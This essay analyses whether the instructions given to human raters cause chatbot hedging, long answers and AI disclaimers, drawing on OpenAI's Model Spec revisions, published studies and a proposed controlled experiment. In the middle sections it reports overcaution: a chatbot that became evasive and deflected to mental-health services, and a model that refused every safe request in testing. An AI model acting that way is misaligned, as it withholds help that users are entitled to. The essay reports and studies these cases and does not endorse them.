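The written guidance encourages clarifying questions, but the method of collecting ratings discourages them. Schulman's explanation of long answers was that a clarifying question looks incomplete when raters judge one message at a time. If ChatGPT began asking more questions after raters received this guidance, their preference for complete answers is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI has since advertised something closer to the opposite, at least for professional tasks. In March 2026, it described GPT-5.4 as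 delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth".

According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 Model Spec had one section on a warm, empathetic conversational style and another on formatting and delivery, which mentioned "neat bullet points" and "concise code snippets". OpenAI expanded the guidance on the model's default personality that September.

OpenAI then removed most of this material. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Models are now supposed to adapt their style to what people prefer.

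Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He objected to the label "style guidance" because OpenAI had applied it to the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious. The label is therefore little help in working out how many rules on length were removed. He also reported that, under the new text, the model should cover all its bases, where possible, when a question is ambiguous. That could make answers longer even though it isn't a rule about length.

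Now that OpenAI has removed the old rules, answers should get shorter if the rules had been making them long, or longer if the rules had been restraining raters who like long answers. But OpenAI replaced the rules with an instruction to follow people's preferences, and raters who like long answers could treat that as permission to reward length.

### Guidance on self-description

None of the principles in the 2024 draft required the model to say that it was an AI. The closest was a rule that the model should not have personal opinions. Like Sparrow's similar rule, this one could encourage disclaimers without requiring them.

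OpenAI did ask for some other disclaimers. When a user pressed the model to pick a side, it was supposed to add that its reply did not necessarily reflect its developer's view. On medical, legal and financial questions, it was supposed to say briefly that it could not give professional advice and recommend a professional when appropriate.

OpenAI's example of a medical answer is milder than this rule. A user reports getting dizzy after standing up too fast. The ideal reply takes 109 words to explain the likely cause, list other possible causes, suggest standing up slowly and recommend a doctor if the dizziness is severe or frequent. It has no disclaimer about being an AI or being unable to diagnose. The worse reply is a four-word diagnosis. A rater could learn from this pair that a medical answer should be qualified and fairly long, but not that it should open with a disclaimer.

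OpenAI noted that ChatGPT separately displays a general reminder to check important facts. Researchers who count medical disclaimers have to allow for this, because if a company moves a warning from the answers to the page around them, the count will fall even though users still see a warning.

In later versions of the guidance, OpenAI gave the model more reason to describe its limits. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to be explicit when it could not carry out an instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both passages concern the kind of disclaimer that Schulman's team had deliberately taught ChatGPT to give, using about thirty examples.

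If the August section has an effect, the model should mention being an AI more often when users ask for something it can't do, such as making a phone call. The section gives it no reason to do so before a pancake recipe. A rise in disclaimers only for requests the model can't fulfill would suggest that the guidance worked. If disclaimers declined for both kinds of request, something else must have outweighed the guidance.

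### What changed in the models

OpenAI's release notes give dates for changes in both the guidance and the models. These are the ones closest to the three habits. The later entries come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements:

| Date | Change in the Model Spec | Announced change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More guidance on default personality | – |
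| December 2025 | Principles for teenage users, minor edits | – |
| January 2026 | – | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
| March 2026 | – | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer unnecessary caveats |
| May 2026 | – | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| August 2026 | New section on capabilities and limits | – |
| October 2026 | Most detailed style guidance removed | GPT-6 more concise for some users |

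OpenAI made the clearest promise about hedging with the March update, when it said that GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". If raters had simply learned to prefer confidence, the model would have used fewer caveats but probably more flat declarations. OpenAI credited user feedback, not new guidance, and the most recent revision of the Model Spec had mainly concerned teenagers.

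This is evidence that the published text didn't cause the change, but it is weaker evidence against rater instructions, because OpenAI could have responded to the complaints by sending raters a new private rule about caveats. It could also have changed the reward signals or the fine-tuning data.

The notes contain no counts of caveats or words for these updates. OpenAI correctly remarked that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks, but it could still have counted caveats in a fixed set of answers before and after each update. On length, the YapBench scores of OpenAI's main models mostly improved after GPT-4 Turbo.

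Users might also notice an improvement that word counts don't measure. In February 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant would more reliably put the most important information first. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, a 200-word answer is less annoying when "Lima" comes at the start instead of the end.

In its January update, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the text a developer places before a user's conversation. Such a change takes effect immediately and needs no new training or ratings. If OpenAI had asked for shorter answers the same way, someone comparing conversations from December and February could easily have mistaken the result for an effect of new ratings.

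Changing one habit can also disturb other behavior. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't explain the connection, but the two versions differed in more than the length of their answers.

The October 2026 updates come closest to a comparison between models under the same guidance. OpenAI published the new Model Spec on the same day that it made GPT-6 more concise for Free, Go and signed-out users. For Plus and Pro users, OpenAI updated only the model that ChatGPT can switch to when they reach their GPT-6 limit, and left the main GPT-6 model unchanged. Since the Model Spec covered all of these models, its publication can't explain why only some of them became more concise.

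That also does not show that the new text has no effect. OpenAI was still exploring ways to train models on the new values, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admitted its models did not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI had made the same admission a year earlier. A model released on the day of a revision may have learned from the previous version, or from drafts of the new one.

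GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, came too soon afterward to settle the question. OpenAI said its two GPT-6.2 models used fewer output tokens than their predecessors on demanding tasks. Output tokens can include reasoning that users never see, so the reduction may come from shorter reasoning rather than shorter answers.

### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence

Very different changes in training can produce the same change in a chatbot. The invented chatbot from the earlier examples ends up hedging on 65% of questions, and there are at least three ways to bring that down to 36%:

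| What the developer changes | Raters choose the hedged answer | Hedging before reinforcement learning | β | Hedging afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 20% | 0.1 | 65% |
| Rater instructions | 52% | 20% | 0.1 | 36% |
| Demonstrations or base model | 55% | 7% | 0.1 | 36% |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 55% | 20% | 0.25 | 36% |

Users see only the last column. The developer can check whether raters' choices changed, but that isn't enough to show that the new guidance caused the change if the raters were comparing answers from a more accurate model.

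Model updates usually combine several changes, which may include a new base model, new fine-tuning data, different reward signals and a different system prompt. GPT-5.3 Instant was also more accurate than its predecessor, according to OpenAI, and a more accurate model needs fewer caveats.

Changes in the models can also lead to changes in the guidance. OpenAI based the first draft partly on documentation and experience it already had. In August 2026, it removed instructions written for models that did not reason before answering, because the instructions were outdated. Someone who compared only the dates could have credited the new text with the change in the models that prompted it.

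A company that rewrites its guidance to discourage a habit will probably try to reduce it in other ways too, which makes a later decline weaker evidence that the original instructions caused the habit. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that instructions caused a chatbot's hedging. If they did, there is a 90% chance that hedging will fall after the company rewrites them. If they didn't, there is still a 75% chance, because the company will also change the data, the rewards or the system prompt. Seeing hedging fall should then raise that person's confidence that the instructions were the cause only from 50% to 55%. If hedging doesn't fall, their confidence should drop to 29%.

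*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Running the same tests on successive models would show whether their behavior was getting closer to the document, but not whether raters who read it had caused the change.

### What would count against the instructions

New instructions that leave raters' choices unchanged would count against the instructions as a cause, as would changed choices that leave the chatbot's habit intact. Two other observations could also weaken the claim, even without a controlled experiment:

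- **The habit declines while the instructions stay the same.** The March 2026 reduction in caveats would be an example if OpenAI confirmed that its private guidance on caveats had not changed either.
- **The change doesn't match the wording.** OpenAI's 2024 ranking should reduce hedging mainly where the model is likely to be right. If hedging fell just as much on questions that the model usually gets wrong, a general push toward confidence would explain it better.

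When a habit declines under unchanged instructions, the cause of the decline can differ from the cause of the habit. For example, OpenAI could have created over-hedging in 2022 by telling raters to reward humility, then reduced it in 2026 with a system prompt or a more accurate base model while leaving the old instruction in place. The decline would show that the instruction wasn't enough to sustain over-hedging in the newer model. It would be weaker evidence about what caused over-hedging in InstructGPT, which had a different base model and different training data.

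## Has anyone changed only the rater instructions and measured the result?

None of the studies of hedging, length and AI disclaimers covered so far has changed only the instructions given to human raters and measured the result. To do so, researchers would give comparable groups of people instructions that differ in one line, train a model on each group's ratings, and measure how much each model hedges, how long its answers are, and how often it adds AI disclaimers. Developers may have run such tests privately. Published studies have covered parts of the experiment. Kundu and colleagues changed only the written principles, but their rater was a language model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured what human raters like, but gave them all the same instructions.

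### The same answers judged by different principles

An AI rater gets its instructions with every pair of answers, so researchers can change the wording and keep everything else the same. Kundu and colleagues had the same AI rater judge the same pairs of answers twice, once using their 20 principles against specific traits and once using nine general principles about what is good for humanity. Any difference between the two resulting reward models had to come from the principles.

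The general principles were almost as effective overall, but they were weakest against a chatbot's insistence on having a self-identity. On that trait, the reward model scored the desired answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that self-identity has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. It is also the trait closest to AI disclaimers, so a developer who wants to change how a chatbot describes itself may need a rule specifically about that.

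That comparison covered only the reward models. When the researchers then trained chatbots, they changed more than the principles. *C3AI* (2025) states that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on written principles follows individual ones.

The chatbots still provide evidence about disclaimers. One was trained with a reward model based only on the general principles, with no helpfulness ratings, and it often began its answers with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". In one example, a user asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power. Before this training, it chose immortality. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, it replied that it was simply a digital assistant with no desires. After 500, it said that it was not designed to advise on such questions and offered information about mental health services.

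None of the nine principles asks for a disclaimer, although several favor answers in which the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests. Kundu and colleagues blame the evasiveness on over-training without helpfulness ratings. A second chatbot, also trained with those ratings, was not evasive in this way, but several of its printed answers still contain "As an AI system". The researchers didn't count either phrase. Most of the printed questions ask about the model's own wishes or opinions, so they don't show whether it would have added a disclaimer to other kinds of answers, such as a recipe.

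The same paper offers weak evidence that instructions to people can matter too. The researchers told crowdworkers who compared answers for harmlessness to penalize evasive ones if both were harmless. By this measure, the chatbot trained without helpfulness ratings got worse late in training, as it became more evasive. On a separate harmfulness score that did not penalize evasion, it was the least harmful of the three chatbots tested. That score came from a model trained to predict people's ratings of how well attempts to provoke harmful answers had succeeded. Kundu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to evasiveness. But the two measures also used different tasks and conversations, so the instruction was not the only difference.

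### What detailed rules did to refusals

OpenAI has tested written rules about style more directly, though for refusals and not for ordinary answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to turn down most harmful requests with a short apology, a statement that it couldn't help, and nothing more. They split this policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". An AI rater estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and the researchers added the results to the ordinary reward:

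total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of the answer, usually one of those probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that answers ranked in the order the policy required. The rules therefore affected reinforcement learning directly, and no reward model had to learn them from comparisons.

Some of the rules concerned length and disclaimers. An ordinary refusal was not supposed to include anything else. In replies to users who might harm themselves, the policy favored a disclaimer, for instance that the chatbot was not a trained professional.

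For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on ratings from people who had worked under similar instructions for months. Those instructions told raters to give a perfect refusal 7 points out of 7 and to score excessively wordy ones lower. The table shows how often medium-sized models refused harmful requests in exactly the required style:

| Training | After fine-tuning on demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
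|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0% | 0% |
| Human demonstrations and ratings added | 54% | 94% |
| Synthetic demonstrations and rules added | 56% | 77% |
| Synthetic demonstrations added, no rules | 56% | 0% |
| Rules added, no synthetic demonstrations | 0% | 62% |

The human raters' data had the largest effect, although their comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The AI rater that enforced the rules also judged the style, which should have favored the models trained on the rules. The result is good evidence that people working from detailed instructions can give a chatbot a specific, concise style. It doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the model trained only on helpfulness data also lacked examples of harmful requests.

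In the fourth row, fine-tuning taught the model the required style, but reinforcement learning with a reward model that did not reward that style then removed it completely. If a line about humility affected only the demonstrations raters wrote, its effect could disappear in the same way.

Rules also don't change behavior they don't mention. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the paper's model trained on the rules replied that there was "no 'perfect' strategy" and that success depended on various factors. The researchers labeled this answer ideal. The hedge is milder and fairer than InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin, but it has the same form, and the policy had no rule against it.

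### When the instructions leave something out

Mu and colleagues also describe how incomplete instructions to human raters led the first model they trained on the human safety data to refuse every safe request in their tests. They had told raters to collect diverse answers to each prompt, but not how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal for raters to mark down. Only a third of the safe prompts included one, so the data contained three times as many examples in which a refusal was the right answer as examples in which it was the wrong one.

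The researchers corrected the data themselves. For each safe prompt, they replaced one of the inferior answers with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. In a human evaluation, a large model trained on the corrected data answered about 85% of safe requests.

The missing instruction here was about which answers to collect, not what makes an answer good. Its absence led to a habit that nobody wanted, even if every rater judged every pair correctly. InstructGPT's over-hedging could have a similar origin if its comparisons included too few easy questions on which a plain answer won. But Mu and colleagues edited the data instead of issuing new instructions and collecting it again, so they didn't test how much it would have helped to improve the instructions.

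Raters may also rely more on their own preferences when the instructions have gaps. In one of the OpenAI experiments, some raters favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues warn that underspecified instructions can make a model too cautious or judgmental because raters have to rely on "personal biases".

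### Would people follow a rule as literally as an AI rater?

Experiments with AI raters probably overstate how much a single instruction affects human raters. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, the AI rater saw one principle immediately before it chose between two answers. A human rater may have read the same sentence weeks earlier and half forgotten it. People also guess what the developer meant, so someone told to reward humility might decide that the rule doesn't apply to everyday questions.

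Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate when they answered one narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they had to apply a whole policy. Even on narrow questions, accuracy depended heavily on the model's size, with the largest AI rater answering about 94% correctly and the smallest only 44%. Kundu and colleagues similarly found that the general principles seemed to work only with their largest reward model. A weak effect with a small AI rater could therefore just mean that the model was too small to follow the instruction.

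People can also respond to small changes in wording. Coyne cites survey research in which tiny differences in a question substantially changed the answers. In the refusal experiment, trained human raters had a larger effect on style than the AI rater. The difference between people and AI raters may be smaller when people have clear rules and months of practice.

Literal scoring could matter most for length. Suppose an AI rater uses a checklist that awards one point for each of eight relevant facts, and each fact takes 25 words to explain. A 100-word answer can earn four points and a 200-word answer can earn eight, so training will favor the longer answer even though length isn't on the checklist. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.03 points per word, each fact still earns a net 0.25 points, and training favors including all eight. At 0.05 points per word, each fact loses 0.25 points, and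 training favors including none. Real facts differ in value, so the change would be more gradual, but a mild instruction to be brief could easily have no visible effect on a model trained with a checklist that rewards coverage. A human rater would be more likely to stop giving credit for added facts once an answer covered enough.

### Overused words and raters' taste

The work on overused words has the opposite weakness, because it tests people but never varies their instructions. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had become suspiciously common in scientific abstracts. They asked people to choose between abstracts with and without such words, but the result was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

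In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward first compared a small Llama base model with a version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and then on preferences. Both models continued nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts from 2020, each cut off halfway. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the other's, about 85 times as often.

This comparison can't show which part of Meta's training made the difference, because the second version had also gone through fine-tuning and safety training. Such training doesn't always amplify a habit, either. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found a few em dashes in text from another Llama base model and none in text from its instruction-trained version, though the samples were small.

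Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters might have caused the increase. They had the instruction-trained Llama write many abstracts from the same notes and picked 30 pairs of almost equal length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the words that had become more common, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants received a neutral instruction to say which abstract they preferred overall.

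They chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Even a preference that small could have a large effect, because under the reinforcement learning formula used earlier, it would multiply the odds of a feature by about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance test compares the result with 0% instead of the 50% expected if people had no preference. Recalculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

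"Nuanced" also fits the explanation poorly. It had the largest increase of any word, but in the pairs where it appeared, people chose the abstract with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out, as "delve" did. Meta's raters might have reacted differently before such words became known as signs of AI writing, and new participants can't recreate those conditions. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanism behind overused words as unsettled.

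The method would still suit a study of hedging and disclaimers. It keeps the two answers almost equal in length and gives raters no reason to favor either, so it comes close to measuring taste alone. Researchers could add a second group of raters, give them one extra line of instructions, and compare the two groups' choices to measure the effect of that line. To learn whether those choices change a chatbot, they would also have to train models on them, which Juzek and Ward did not do.

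### Designing the missing experiment

The experiment needs at least four sets of instructions, identical except for one line:

| Instruction set | The line that differs |
|---|---|
| Control | "Read both answers before you choose." |
| Humility | "Reward answers that admit the limits of what they know." |
| Thoroughness | "Reward answers that cover the subject completely." |
| Self-description | "Reward answers that are clear about coming from an AI." |

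The control set includes a harmless line so that all four documents are about the same length. The researchers would recruit raters from one pool and assign them to the sets at random, without telling them what the study was about. All raters would see the same prompts and candidate answers, use the same interface and follow the same rule for ties.

Raters also have to read the line under test. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of their participants, mostly for missing instructions hidden in the text as attention checks. A short quiz on the whole document would show who had read it without drawing attention to that line.

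Some pairs should differ in only one habit, such as whether the answer includes "As an AI language model". Others should be ordinary pairs of model answers, in which hedges, length and accuracy vary together, because developers train on pairs like these. The questions should include easy, hard and contested ones, because an instruction about humility would be working as intended if it made raters prefer hedged answers only when the question was hard.

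**Stage one: the raters' choices.** This stage is relatively cheap because it needs no training. If each choice were independent, telling a 50% preference for hedged answers from a 55% preference would take about 1,570 comparisons per instruction set, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one person's choices resemble each other. If each rater makes m choices, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

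1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each rater makes 20 choices and the correlation between choices by the same rater is 0.1, the sample must be 2.9 times as large as it would be if all choices were independent. Each set of instructions therefore needs about 4,500 comparisons from roughly 230 people.

**Stage two: the chatbots.** The researchers would train a reward model on the ratings from each set, then train chatbots from the same starting model with the same settings. They should also ask separate raters to write demonstrations under each set of instructions, and combine the two kinds of data in every way:

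| | Comparisons under control instructions | Comparisons under humility instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations under control instructions** | Neither route | Effect through ratings |
| **Demonstrations under humility instructions** | Effect through imitation | Both routes together |

Given what happened to OpenAI's refusal style, the effect through imitation might disappear during reinforcement learning. It might also combine with the effect through ratings.

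**Measuring the habits.** People who don't know how each chatbot was trained would judge the same new prompts from all of them:

- *Hedging:* the share of answers with an unnecessary qualification on questions that have a clear answer. Stated doubt, vagueness and lists of viewpoints need separate counts. On hard questions, the researchers would check whether the chatbot expressed more doubt when it was wrong.
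- *Verbosity:* the number of words beyond a short sufficient answer. For open-ended questions, Wu and colleagues suggest asking how much relevant information a text delivers for the effort of reading it.
- *AI disclaimers:* the share of answers that mention being an AI, counted separately for requests where this is useful, such as sending an email, and requests where it isn't, such as a recipe.

Every chatbot should be tested on all three measures, because one line can affect several habits. The humility line, for example, would probably lengthen answers too, since caveats take up space. If all three experimental lines lengthened answers by the same amount, raters might be responding more to the word "reward" or to extra rules in general than to what the rules say.

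### Why one chatbot per instruction is not enough

Suppose the control chatbot hedges on 20% of easy questions and the humility chatbot on 25%. Researchers would need about 1,090 prompts for each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This calculation accounts only for chance in which prompts they chose. Two chatbots trained under identical instructions will also differ, because they learned from different raters' choices and because training is partly random.

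Suppose the variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a made-up but plausible figure, and the instructions have no effect. Researchers who trained one chatbot per set of instructions, tested each on 1,090 prompts and ignored this variation would find a "significant" difference 46% of the time. With ten times as many prompts, they would find one 80% of the time. They would measure the two chatbots more precisely but still not know why they differed.

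Repeated runs solve this problem. Under the same assumptions, the researchers would need about eight chatbots per set, each tested on 1,090 prompts, to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. With unlimited prompts, they would still need seven.

Each run should use ratings from a different group of people, because raters who share a supervisor or a chat room can come to interpret the rules the same way. If one supervisor explained that humility meant listing every possible factor, all eight chatbots trained on that group's ratings would reflect that interpretation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about stressful working conditions. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects many raters in the same direction, and correlation between raters reduces the number of independent judgments. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for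 testing it, with no data yet, but the statistical point applies equally to a shared supervisor. The researchers should therefore assign whole groups to the instruction sets at random and keep the groups from talking to each other.

A line about humility in the rater instructions may have a different effect with current models than it did in 2022, when raters saw more obvious falsehoods. To test OpenAI's explanation for InstructGPT, researchers would therefore need candidate answers with about as many errors as the originals. OpenAI is best placed to run this test if it has kept its old data. It could show the 2022 answers to new raters, give half of the raters the line about humility, and check whether that half chose the hedged answers more often.
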